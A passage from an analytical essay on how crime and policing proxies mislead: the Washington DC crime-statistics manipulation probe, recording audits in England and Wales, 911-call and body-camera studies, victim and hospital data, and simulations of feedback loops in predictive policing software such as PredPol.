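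Democrats on the House Oversight Committee replied five days later with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which states that all eight commanders testified to a significant fall in crime since 2023. Commander A, one of the majority's most critical witnesses, told the committee, "We are nowhere near where we were in 2023." The Democrats also say that nobody directed commanders to manipulate data intentionally. They quote Commander D as never having felt pressure to choose less serious categories. Commander D also thought that most endangerment cases would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge of a weapon, a lesser offence. If so, the new endangerment category often made the recorded offence more serious.

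Each party chose its quotations, and the Democrats complain that the majority kept the full transcripts from the public. According to Newsday (2025), Mayor Muriel Bowser, a Democrat, counted 22 block quotes about Smith's management style in the majority report, 20 of them from two officials. But the Democrats go too far when they say that commanders "consistently" denied feeling pressure to downgrade offences. Commander A described an instruction about a particular shooting, and another commander's different experience doesn't contradict that.

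Both sides quote Commander B, and the two quotations are compatible. The Democrats cite the commander's remark that hiding crimes would lead the chief to move officers out of the district. Commanders therefore had a reason to want accurate figures as well as a reason to want low ones, and which was stronger could easily differ between districts.

The federal prosecutors' investigation didn't settle the matter. Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for Washington and a Trump appointee, said her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and found that a "significant number" were misclassified in ways that made crime look lower, but she brought no charges. The Democrats cite a leaked draft of her office's report, which they say identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been an assault with a dangerous weapon. It also found ten aggravated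 assaults that should have been in that category. These numbers give little support to the claim that officials downgraded gun assaults on a large scale.

### The internal investigation and the termination notices

The evidence about theft is better. The Washington Times (2026) describes a 554-page report by the department's own investigators. One captain admitted improperly labelling crimes as less serious, and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff" at the briefings. The investigators said he had moved 360 thefts into "taking property without right". His admission is stronger evidence than most of the congressional testimony because he was describing his own misconduct and risked his career by doing so, though blaming his superiors also helped to excuse him. Washington records well over 10,000 thefts a year, so 360 would barely change the citywide total, but they could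 make a big difference to one district's figures.

The investigators also found that Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences, which he said he did for accuracy. They linked 19 officers in all to misconduct over crime data. They did not accuse Smith of directing anyone to lower the figures, although several officials said her treatment of subordinates made them willing to do it. If that is right, a chief who punishes people for reporting unfavourable figures can get false ones without asking for them.

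On 4 May 2026 the department served 13 officials with notices proposing disciplinary action. WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* (2026) quotes the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, as saying the next day, "No one was fired". Lybrand (2026), in *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*, reports that the officials faced possible termination and that some were already on leave over other matters. The disciplinary process can go to arbitration and take years, according to Gathright and Davies in *Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*.

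Pamela Keith, a lawyer for one of the captains, told Gathright and Davies that some managers had only corrected mistakes. Department policy forbids supervisors to change the classification in another officer's report, so even an accurate correction could break the rules. Keith thinks others may well have manipulated figures to win promotion or favour. Counting altered reports therefore can't establish how many were falsified. Someone would have to compare the officer's description of each incident with the category chosen.

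### Whether Washington became safer

The police union argues that the recorded fall in crime was not real. It cites federal data in which violent crime in Washington rose by nearly 2% in 2024, while the city reported a 28% fall. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The federal system counts victims, while the city counts incidents, and it includes reports from other agencies, such as the transit police. The federal system also treats an assault with pepper spray as aggravated, while the city may record it as a simple assault.

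These differences matter somewhat, but a fixed difference in definitions should affect the recorded level of crime more than its trend, so it doesn't obviously explain a gap of 30 percentage points in one year. Part of the gap could come from offences moving into categories that the city's daily report leaves out. This could happen legitimately, because of new laws, or through misclassification.

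Killings are a better test because they are hard to reclassify. Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* reports 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025, a fall of 53% in two years. Bowser also cited hospital data, which the police do not control, showing that firearm injuries were 33% lower in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Serious gun violence almost certainly fell. Both measures provide little evidence about theft, where the captain admitted altering reports.

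A police force can thus falsify a proxy while the outcome it is meant to measure improves. The managers who altered reports are still at fault even though killings fell, but their alterations are not evidence for Trump's claim that violent crime was rising. Christiano's forecast also requires that the public be no safer, whereas the evidence suggests that serious violence in Washington fell.

Police data for 2026 may reflect the earlier practices. By mid-May, killings were down 36% from a year earlier and robberies were down 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37%. The department had introduced compulsory training in crime classification in February, and its managers were under investigation. Officers may have begun to record incidents as serious assaults that they would previously have put in another category. But a real increase in assaults would produce the same figures.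 Hospital records would be a better way to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why the Washington system missed it

The Inspector General examined the department's safeguards at Bowser's request and published the results in July 2026. The inspectors did not test whether past crime figures were accurate. WTOP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) states in a summary line that there was no evidence of intentional manipulation, which readers could easily misread as clearing the department. However, staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted.

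Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, separate from patrol, whose examiners compared each report's narrative with its classification and could send the report back. The department disbanded the unit and never replaced it. In its current records system, Mark43, authorised users could change the classification of an approved report without a second approval and without the original officer being told. The software logged these edits, but no one had the job of routinely reading the logs. The department's risk managers had never assessed the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations began.

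In August 2025 a dispatcher caught a police supervisor's honest mistake by luck. The supervisor had told the dispatcher to log three calls under a single complaint number, believing that they concerned one event. The dispatcher, who worked for a separate city agency, questioned the instruction, and the calls turned out to concern three burglaries. Otherwise, two of the burglaries could have been left out of the figures.

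The department accepted all five of the Inspector General's recommendations and is setting up a branch to audit reports. It declined one element, a comparison of emergency calls with the crime reports that follow, saying that call operators aren't trained in criminal law and their first impressions often turn out wrong. The Inspector General asked it to reconsider, because such a comparison can reveal calls that never became crime reports, which an audit of finished reports cannot find.

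### Checking the calls in England and Wales

Inspectors in England and Wales have made this comparison nationally. In 2013, James Patrick, a constable and analyst in London's Metropolitan Police, told a parliamentary committee that officers were manipulating figures, for example by recording burglaries as lesser offences. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary then examined all 43 forces and published *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014). Its inspectors sampled more than 10,000 reports of crime from the public and checked whether police had recorded each one as the rules required.

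They estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The shortfall was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. They also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them, about a fifth, wrong.

Carelessness probably explains much of the under-recording. The inspectorate blamed poor supervision and weak knowledge of the recording rules, among other things. But in its survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those responsible for recording decisions said that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. Unlike the New York retirees, these respondents were still in their jobs, and the inspectors could compare their answers with independent evidence of missing records. The audit is still much stronger evidence of how many crimes went unrecorded than of why.

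Later inspections found that the estimated recording rate had risen from about 81% in 2014 to just over 90% by 2020, and it later reached about 92%. Progress was uneven, however, and in December 2020 inspectors estimated that Greater Manchester Police had failed to record about 80,000 crimes in a year, more than a fifth of those reported. The chief constable stood down within days.

Better recording increased the crime figures. If the recording rate rises from 81% to 92% and nothing else changes, recorded crime goes up by about 14%. Recorded violence more than doubled in the five years after March 2014, partly because the counting rules also changed, while the Crime Survey showed no comparable rise. Judging chief constables by recorded violence in those years would have penalised those who had improved their recording. A model that forecasts crime from the same records would have the same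 difficulty distinguishing better recording from more violence.

Patrick, Schoolcraft and Djossou could expose false figures because they worked where officers produced them. Auditors could go further because they could usually check a false classification against another record, such as an officer's written narrative or the log of a call, but a victim who never calls the police leaves no such record.

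## Studies of calls and complaints from the public

Researchers study the victims whom audits miss by looking for sudden changes in the number of calls or complaints after an event such as a scandal or the introduction of body cameras. A fall in either count could mean that less went wrong or that people had stopped expecting the police to help.

### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

*Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) tests whether news of police violence makes people less willing to report crime, using the date when the beating of Frank Jude became widely known. A group of mostly off-duty white police officers beat Jude, an unarmed black man, in Milwaukee in October 2004. The doctor who admitted him to hospital photographed his injuries because they were too extensive to describe in writing. Few people knew about the beating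 until 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* put one of the photographs on its front page.

The researchers obtained the city's 911 records and kept the calls that reported crimes or disturbances, leaving out fires, medical emergencies and car accidents. For each of 596 small neighbourhoods, they counted the calls made each week from March 2004 to December 2005. They then estimated the trend before the story appeared, extended it beyond that date, and compared it with the actual number of calls, adjusting for the season and for the number of crimes that police recorded each week. Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series.

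Desmond and colleagues estimated that residents made about 110,000 calls in the following year, 22,200 fewer than the earlier trend implied, or roughly one in six of the expected calls. More than half of the missing calls would have come from black neighbourhoods. Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trust in the police, rose over the same period, so a shortage of operators probably wasn't the cause. They also counted 87 homicides in the six months from March 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. They suggest that the loss of calls made the city less safe, but homicides in one city can rise for many other reasons.

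*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on an outlier in the final week, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on calls in general or on calls about violence. One week could change the result because the original analysis fitted a curve to the weeks after the story, and an extreme value at the end of a series can bend the whole curve. Zoorob also plotted the raw data, and the number of calls was steady in the weeks around the story.

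In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) accept that the outlier needed scrutiny and that calls did not visibly drop. But they note that the story appeared in February, when crime is at its lowest. Recorded crime rose as the weather warmed, while calls stayed fairly flat, so people may have been making fewer calls per crime. When they excluded the final week and adjusted for temperature, they again found a decline, though in this analysis calls returned to the expected level within a few months.

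The dispute is therefore about how many calls there would have been without the story. The seasonal argument is reasonable, but Desmond and colleagues added the temperature adjustment only after seeing the criticism. They also use recorded crime to show that crime was rising, but recorded crime depends partly on people calling. Their original analysis found that the decline lasted more than a year. If it lasted only a few months, the figure of 22,200 is probably much too high. *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020) gives their case little support. It examines 25 well-publicised cases of police brutality in 22 American cities and reports little evidence that 911 calls fell.

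### Comparing calls with gunshots

A count of calls is more informative alongside a measure of crime that doesn't depend on anyone calling. Many American cities have microphones on buildings that detect gunfire and estimate where it came from. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, used the detections to calculate the number of 911 calls per detected gunshot in 13 cities during 2020, the year a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Early that year, cities where more people disliked the police had fewer calls per gunshot. The total number of calls had almost no relation to what people thought of the police.

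After the murder, detected gunshots more than doubled and 911 calls fell by nearly 25%, so calls per gunshot fell by more than 50%. That ratio is a poor measure of how much reporting changed, because most 911 calls have nothing to do with guns. If gunfire doubled while other crimes stayed the same, and people were just as willing to call, calls per gunshot would still fall by almost half. Ang and colleagues partly address this problem by showing a similar pattern for calls about gunfire alone. Those calls increased for about four weeks during the protests and then dropped quickly.

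The microphones also mistake fireworks and backfiring cars for gunshots. The researchers therefore left out New Year and the Fourth of July, and they got similar results using gun deaths and injuries instead of detected shots. City Journal's *Did George Floyd Death Weaken Trust in Cops* objects that the study may have picked up a decline in policing rather than in trust. Ang and colleagues found little sign that police were responding more slowly, and their result held when they excluded the calls that officers were most likely to have started themselves.

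Their best evidence about motives comes from the national victim survey. Among people who hadn't reported a crime, those victimised after the murder were more likely to give mistrust of the police or fear of harassment as the main reason. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) found broadly consistent results for less publicised police killings in Minneapolis. Gunfire increased near the killings, but 911 calls did not, and the police were no less active there than elsewhere.

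This is better evidence than the Milwaukee study that people can report less as violence gets worse. No one was trying to reduce the number of calls in 2020, but any system scored on how few calls came in would have appeared to do well that summer.

### Body cameras and complaints

Complaints about officers raise the same problem, and the best experiments on it come from trials of body cameras. Police in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, began the first randomised trial of the cameras in February 2012. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) describes how a computer program assigned 988 shifts over a year, about half with cameras and half without. Farrar was the city's police chief. All 54 frontline officers took part, wearing cameras on some shifts but not on others.

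The public filed 24 complaints in the year before the trial and three during it, a fall of 88%, although officers had nearly as many contacts with the public as before. However, two of the three complaints arose from shifts with cameras and one from a shift without, so the randomised comparison provides no evidence that the cameras caused the fall. Complaints had also varied before the trial, with 36, 51 and 24 in the three preceding years, so they had already halved once without cameras.

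Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers learned to behave better on camera and carried the habit over to their other shifts. This could be right. Recorded uses of force fell from 67 to 25 and became less common on both kinds of shift, though they were still about twice as common on shifts without cameras. But if the habit carried over completely for complaints, the random assignment can't measure the effect, and the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison in one city. Ariel and colleagues acknowledge that a change in reporting might explain the results and that they couldn't rule it out.

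*Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern across seven trials. Complaints fell by 93% after officers began wearing cameras, with no significant difference between shifts with and without them. More trials of the same design can't show whether good behaviour spread between shifts or something else reduced complaints everywhere.

The Washington trial avoided some of these difficulties by assigning cameras to officers instead of shifts. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports on 2,224 officers followed for at least seven months, of whom 1,189 were assigned cameras and 1,035 were not. The researchers counted complaints made to the department and to a separate Office of Police Complaints. Officers mostly kept to their assignments. Those in the camera group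 uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 in the other group.

Yokum and colleagues found no detectable effect on complaints or the use of force. They estimated that cameras led to 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 41, so the plausible range runs from about 23 fewer to 137 more. Officers with and without cameras often attended the same calls, which could have hidden a benefit. But if good behaviour had spread as it supposedly did in Rialto, complaints should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, and they fell in neither. Washington might differ from Rialto in other ways. For example, bystanders there often film the police on their phones, so one more camera may have made little difference.

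Reviews that combine many studies suggest a modest fall in complaints. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, analysed 30 studies and estimated that complaints fell by 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30.0% to 0.7%. They could not tell whether encounters had improved or people had become less likely to complain. Calls to the police did not fall, which somewhat eases the concern that cameras deter people from reporting crimes. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, covered American police reforms more broadly, though over half of their 18 studies concerned cameras. They estimated that complaints fell by 18%, but the interval ran from a 39% fall to a 12% rise. The two reviews share some trials, so their similar estimates are weaker evidence than two independent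 estimates would be.

### Why complaints might fall

Even if cameras do reduce complaints by about 17%, that could be good or bad news. There are at least four ways it might happen:

| Explanation | What changes | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better conduct | Officers give people less cause to complain | Outsiders' ratings of a random sample of footage |
| Fewer frivolous complaints | People drop claims that footage would disprove | Footage of encounters that led to withdrawn complaints |
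| Discouraged complainants | People with good grounds decide not to complain | Interviews with people who recently dealt with the police |
| Changed filing rules | Staff count fewer of the grievances they receive | Letters, calls and visits compared with the complaints register |

The second and third can result from the same practice. In Arnold Ventures' *What Does the Science Say About Police Using Body Worn Cameras*, Lum describes early reports of police agencies showing people the footage of their encounters. Someone who had invented an accusation might then withdraw it, but so might a man an officer had shoved without good reason, if the video also showed him swearing at the officer.

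The share of complaints that investigators uphold doesn't distinguish between these cases either. It should rise if frivolous complaints disappear, but it could also rise if the process becomes so tiring that only people with overwhelming evidence persist. The number of complaints could also stay constant even though officers treat people better, if the people they do mistreat become more willing to complain because they now expect a video to support them. Two such changes could have offset each other in Washington, where there was no detectable effect, though there is no particular evidence that they did.

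Interviewing people who have dealt with the police is probably the most direct way to check whether a fall in complaints reflects better conduct, but it needs a large sample. Suppose officers have 10,000 encounters in a year and mistreat people in 100 of them, and 24 of those people complain. The next year only 12 people complain. Officers may have mistreated 50 people, or they may have mistreated 100 again and half as many complained. A random sample of 500 encounters would include about five cases of mistreatment if conduct had not improved and two or three if mistreatment had halved, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Interviewers would have to reach several thousand people, including some who have good reasons to avoid official callers.

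### Victim surveys and hospital records

Surveys work better for crime because it is common. Interviewers for the US National Crime Victimization Survey speak to more than 200,000 people a year and ask victims whether anyone told the police. According to *Criminal Victimization, 2023* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2024), police learned of 45% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes that year.

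The survey also shows how crime and reports of crime can move in opposite directions. Its estimate of violent crime fell from 23.5 to 22.5 per 1,000 people between 2022 and 2023, while the share reported to police rose from 41.5% to 44.7%. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives about 9.8 reported violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2022 and 10.1 in 2023, a rise of 3% while estimated violent crime fell by 4%. These changes are small enough to be sampling error, but larger changes could also move in opposite directions.

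Surveys miss people who won't tell a stranger about a crime, and their local samples are small. Hospitals can fill part of this gap for violence, because someone with a broken jaw usually needs treatment whatever they think of the police. In Cardiff, Wales, emergency department receptionists asked people injured in assaults where and when the attack happened and what weapon the attacker used. The hospital removed the patients' names and passed the details to the police and the city council, who learned of violent places that were missing from police records. They used this information to change patrol routes, deal with troublesome bars and decide where to use street cameras.

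*Effectiveness of anonymised information sharing and use in health service, police, and local government partnership for preventing violence related injury* (Florence, Shepherd and colleagues, 2011) compared Cardiff with 14 similar cities. The table gives monthly rates per 100,000 people before and after Cardiff began using the shared information. The last column gives the estimated effect after adjusting for other differences between the cities.

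| Measure | Cardiff | Comparison cities | Estimated effect in Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for violence | 7 to 5 | 5 to 8 | 42% lower |
| Woundings recorded by police | 54 to 82 | 54 to 114 | 32% lower |
| Minor assaults recorded by police | 15 to 20 | 42 to 33 | 38% higher |

Hospital admissions fell in Cardiff but rose in the comparison cities, and recorded woundings rose much less in Cardiff than in those cities. Someone who looked only at Cardiff's police records would have concluded that the project had failed, because recorded woundings and minor assaults both rose there.

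Recorded minor assaults could rise as the city became safer for two fairly plausible reasons. Officers already outside a violent bar at closing time can stop a fight after the first punch, so they record a minor assault where there would have been a wounding. They also see scuffles that nobody would have reported. In both cases, a system trained to reduce total recorded assaults could learn to keep officers away from the places where they did the most good.

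The Cardiff study covered only one city, which was not chosen at random, so some other local change may account for part of the effect. Hospital records also miss threats, robberies without injury and victims who do not go to hospital, and admissions depend partly on doctors' decisions and the number of free beds. But the police had no control over those decisions, so a change in police recording is unlikely to explain the fall in admissions.

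### Feeling safe and being safe

Christiano's list of proxies also includes people's reported sense of security. Unlike a low complaint count, feeling safe is part of what the public wants. People who are afraid to go out at night are worse off even if nobody would have attacked them. But fear is a poor measure of how much crime there is.

In October 2023, a Gallup poll found that 40% of Americans were afraid to walk alone at night within a mile of their home, the highest share in three decades. Over roughly the same period, the rate of violent crime in the national victim survey fell by 72%, from 79.8 to 22.5 per 1,000 people. In the same poll, 77% said there was more crime in the country than a year earlier. The victim survey showed no such increase, and the FBI estimated that murders fell by about 12% in 2023.

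Politics seems to explain some of the gap. When Gallup repeated the question about national crime in 2024, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said crime had risen. Local conditions differ, but both groups were asked about the whole country. Few people can judge a national crime rate from their own experience, so they have to rely on what they read and watch, and on what politicians say.

People in these polls were more worried than the crime figures justified, whereas Christiano is concerned that people will feel safe when they aren't. The polls show that fear can change without a matching change in crime, but not that anyone can produce false reassurance on a large scale. Suppose a city ran a neighbourhood alert app and scored it on how safe its users said they felt, much as developers train chatbots on users' ratings. The app could improve its score by sending fewer notices about burglaries.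 The city could detect this by having independent interviewers ask the same residents how safe they felt and whether they had been burgled in the past year.

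## Simulations of crime prediction trained on police records

Police records leave out crimes that victims don't report, and the drug offences they include come mostly from the streets that officers patrol. In the 2010s many police forces began using software trained on these records to forecast where crime would happen. Because no one knows where all crimes actually happen, researchers have studied the effect of these gaps by simulating cities in which they decide the location of every crime.

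### Forecasting crime like aftershocks

The best-known product was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011, according to the news organisation The Markup (2021). *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how an early version worked in Los Angeles. The software divided the city into squares 150 metres across. At 4 a.m. each day, it scored every square using the past 365 days of crime reports. It then listed the 20 highest-scoring squares in each police division for each 12-hour shift, and officers spent their spare time on shift there.

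The scoring model comes from seismology, where researchers use it to forecast aftershocks. Some crimes cluster in a similar way, for instance when burglars return to a street where they have already succeeded. For each square, the model estimates

crimes per day = background rate + the sum, over past crimes, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate is high if the square has had many crimes over the past year. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day (about seven a year), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.018 to the forecast, nearly doubling it, while one 30 days ago adds only 0.001.

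All the inputs are police records, so the model forecasts where people will report crimes or officers will discover them, which may not be where most crimes happen. It also has no term for patrols, and Mohler and colleagues note that police intervention is "unaccounted for by the model". PredPol therefore predicts a proxy, recorded crime, but does not choose actions to reduce it. It does not compare outcomes with and without a patrol, and it is not rewarded if recorded crime falls.

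### Drug records in Oakland

Drug use is a good subject for testing such forecasts because health surveys collect reports of it directly from people, including use the police don't know about. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where the city's drug users lived. They created a synthetic population, a made-up list of residents that matches the census, and used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many of these residents used drugs.

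Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as elsewhere. Residents of both areas were mostly poor and non-white. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and noted which squares it flagged. Patrols that followed its forecasts would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

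To test whether the software would strengthen the pattern in the records as well as reproduce it, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20% more crime in any square the software sent them to. They added these extra crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in those squares then exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin. Nobody had measured how much more crime officers would actually find.

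Lum answers several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group that hosts her work. One objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. She replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, often in private homes. This is only a partial answer, because officers mostly find drugs on people in public places. A national survey would also miss an unusually bad drug problem in one part of Oakland, so drug use was probably less evenly spread than estimated. But a local problem would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to explain a 200-fold gap, so the arrests were very likely a poor guide to drug use.

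### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory, to work out when a feedback loop gets out of control. Suppose a force has one officer and two districts, North and South. Each ball stands for a past crime in the records, and its colour shows the district. Every day has three steps:

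1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols that ball's district. A district with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of getting the patrol.
2. She discovers a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. She puts the ball back. If she discovered a crime, she also adds a new ball of the same colour.

The district she didn't visit gains no balls, however much crime happened there.

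If the two districts have the same crime rate, chance decides how the patrols end up divided, and the police can never tell from the records that the rates are equal. If the model starts with ten balls of each colour, North's long-run share of patrols has a 95% chance of falling between 29% and 71%.

Now suppose the rate is 10% in North and 11% in South. South has 52.4% of the crime, so by Ensign and colleagues' standard it should get 52.4% of the patrols. They prove that its share tends to 100% instead. If the two areas had equal numbers of balls, 1,000 patrols would add about 50 balls for North and 55 for South. South would then get more than half of the next patrols and would also yield more crimes per patrol, so its lead would keep growing. The table shows the average course of this process, without random variation.

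| Patrols so far | North's balls | South's balls | South's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| About 2,000 | 100 | 126 | 56% |
| About 24,000 | 1,000 | 1,585 | 61% |
| About 281,000 | 10,000 | 19,953 | 67% |

South passes its correct share after about 330 patrols, but its share then grows extremely slowly. At one patrol a day, it would take 66 years to reach 61%, and reaching 90% would take about 3 trillion patrols. The theorem describes the long-run outcome, which may have little bearing on the few years a force keeps a piece of software. When crime rates are this similar, early luck matters more.

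Patrols concentrate in the busier district faster when the difference in crime rates is larger or when old records are deleted, because each new record has more influence when there are fewer of them. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day. They gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. In proportion to its offences, the busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 days.

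The proposed correction discounts crimes discovered in the most patrolled areas. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other colour. Suppose North has 90% of the balls and gets 900 of the next 1,000 patrols. Those patrols discover 90 crimes, and the officer records a tenth, or 9. The 100 patrols in South discover 11 crimes, and the officer records nine-tenths, or 9.9. The new records are in the ratio 10 to 11, matching the true crime rates even though North got nine times as many patrols.

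Dividing the discoveries by each district's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding any data (90/0.9 is 100, and 11/0.1 is 110). Ensign and colleagues also filtered PredPol's input in this way, without changing the program. Its forecasts were still noisy but now fluctuated around the correct ratio.

The correction works only if officers are equally likely to notice an offence in either district. If officers in North search twice as many people per patrol, they could find drugs twice as often there, and the corrected records would still exaggerate North's drug problem. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might fail if discoveries don't match true crime rates.

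### Adding reports from victims

A burglary victim can ring the police whether or not an officer is nearby. In the urn model, reports from victims add balls for both districts every day, wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of patrols going to the district with less crime then settles at

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κs]

Here s is that district's correct share, and κ is the two districts' combined rate of victim reports divided by the difference between their discovery rates, with reports and discoveries weighted by their importance in the data. With equal weights and crime rates of 10% and 11%, κ is 0.21/0.01, or 21, and s is 10/21. North's share is therefore 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%, and South's is 53.6%.

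South's correct share is 52.4%, so with victim reports the error is about one percentage point instead of a complete runaway. For the two Oakland districts, the formula gives the busier one about 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. Victim reports therefore remove most of the problem in the urn, but Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, and that PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback in their simulations when they included many victim reports.

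This result assumes that victims are equally likely to report crimes in both districts. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated a city where reporting rates differ between districts. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, that estimated how many people in each of 19 districts were victims of crime and what share of those victims told the police, which ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers generated six years of crimes to match the survey, deleted the unreported ones and trained a PredPol-type model on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest forecasts.

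The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate. On average, the model picked only 20% as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it picked 26% more than it should have. These errors came from differences in how often victims reported. The simulation had no feedback loop, because no officer discovered crimes and patrols did not affect the data. If people in one district lost faith in the police and stopped reporting crimes, such a model would move patrols away even if crime there was rising.

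Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the model often predicted them in the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate does not show which streets had the missing reports. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) develops a way to fit the aftershock model when reports are missing and tests it on a similar simulation of Bogotá.

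### Prediction and ordinary hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Police were mapping crimes and patrolling the worst clusters long before PredPol, so a fair assessment has to compare the software with that older method. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used 207,447 crimes from Baltimore's records for 2019 to 2022 to compare a PredPol-type model with two hot-spot maps, one of crime density over the past month and one over the past year.

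On each simulated day, one of the three methods divided 40 or 400 officers among the city's neighbourhoods. The simulation then randomly selected which of the real crimes recorded for that day the officers detected. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75% chance, and three had 87.5%. The detected crimes joined the data for the next day's forecast. In half of the settings, victims also had a 40% chance of reporting each crime. The researchers used either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, which made eight settings. They ran each setting 20 times, for 300 days from 1 January 2019.

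Semsar and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. By this measure, PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It was usually the fairest method too. PredPol produced the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of officers in five settings, and in officers relative to crime in six.

But PredPol's advantage shrank over time, and by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. The table shows the number of settings in which each measure got worse during the simulation.

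| What got worse | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was better over the 300 days but might be worse in the long run. The evidence for the long-term claim is weaker because the simulation ran from January to late October, so seasonal changes in crime could explain some of the trends. The results show that ordinary hot-spot maps can also produce feedback loops, so a police force would not avoid this problem by going back to maps.

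The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, it increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Lum and Isaac's finding about drug crime in Oakland therefore may not hold for other offences or cities.

Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as if it were all crime, which is the most serious limitation they acknowledge. If police had neglected a neighbourhood for years, its low recorded crime would make it look safe, and sending few officers there would look fair. They also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which excludes the problem found in Bogotá, and assumed patrols deter no crime.

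The simulated 50% chance of detecting each crime in a neighbourhood also seems far too high. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols. Officers record many crimes without arresting anyone, but the simulated rate probably still makes the feedback much stronger than it would be in reality.

### What real police forces did

A simulation is informative about a real police force only if its assumptions roughly hold there. For a runaway loop to develop, officers have to follow the forecasts and record more crime where they patrol, and the force has to feed those records back into the software without correction. The patrols must also deter too little crime to cancel out the extra recording.

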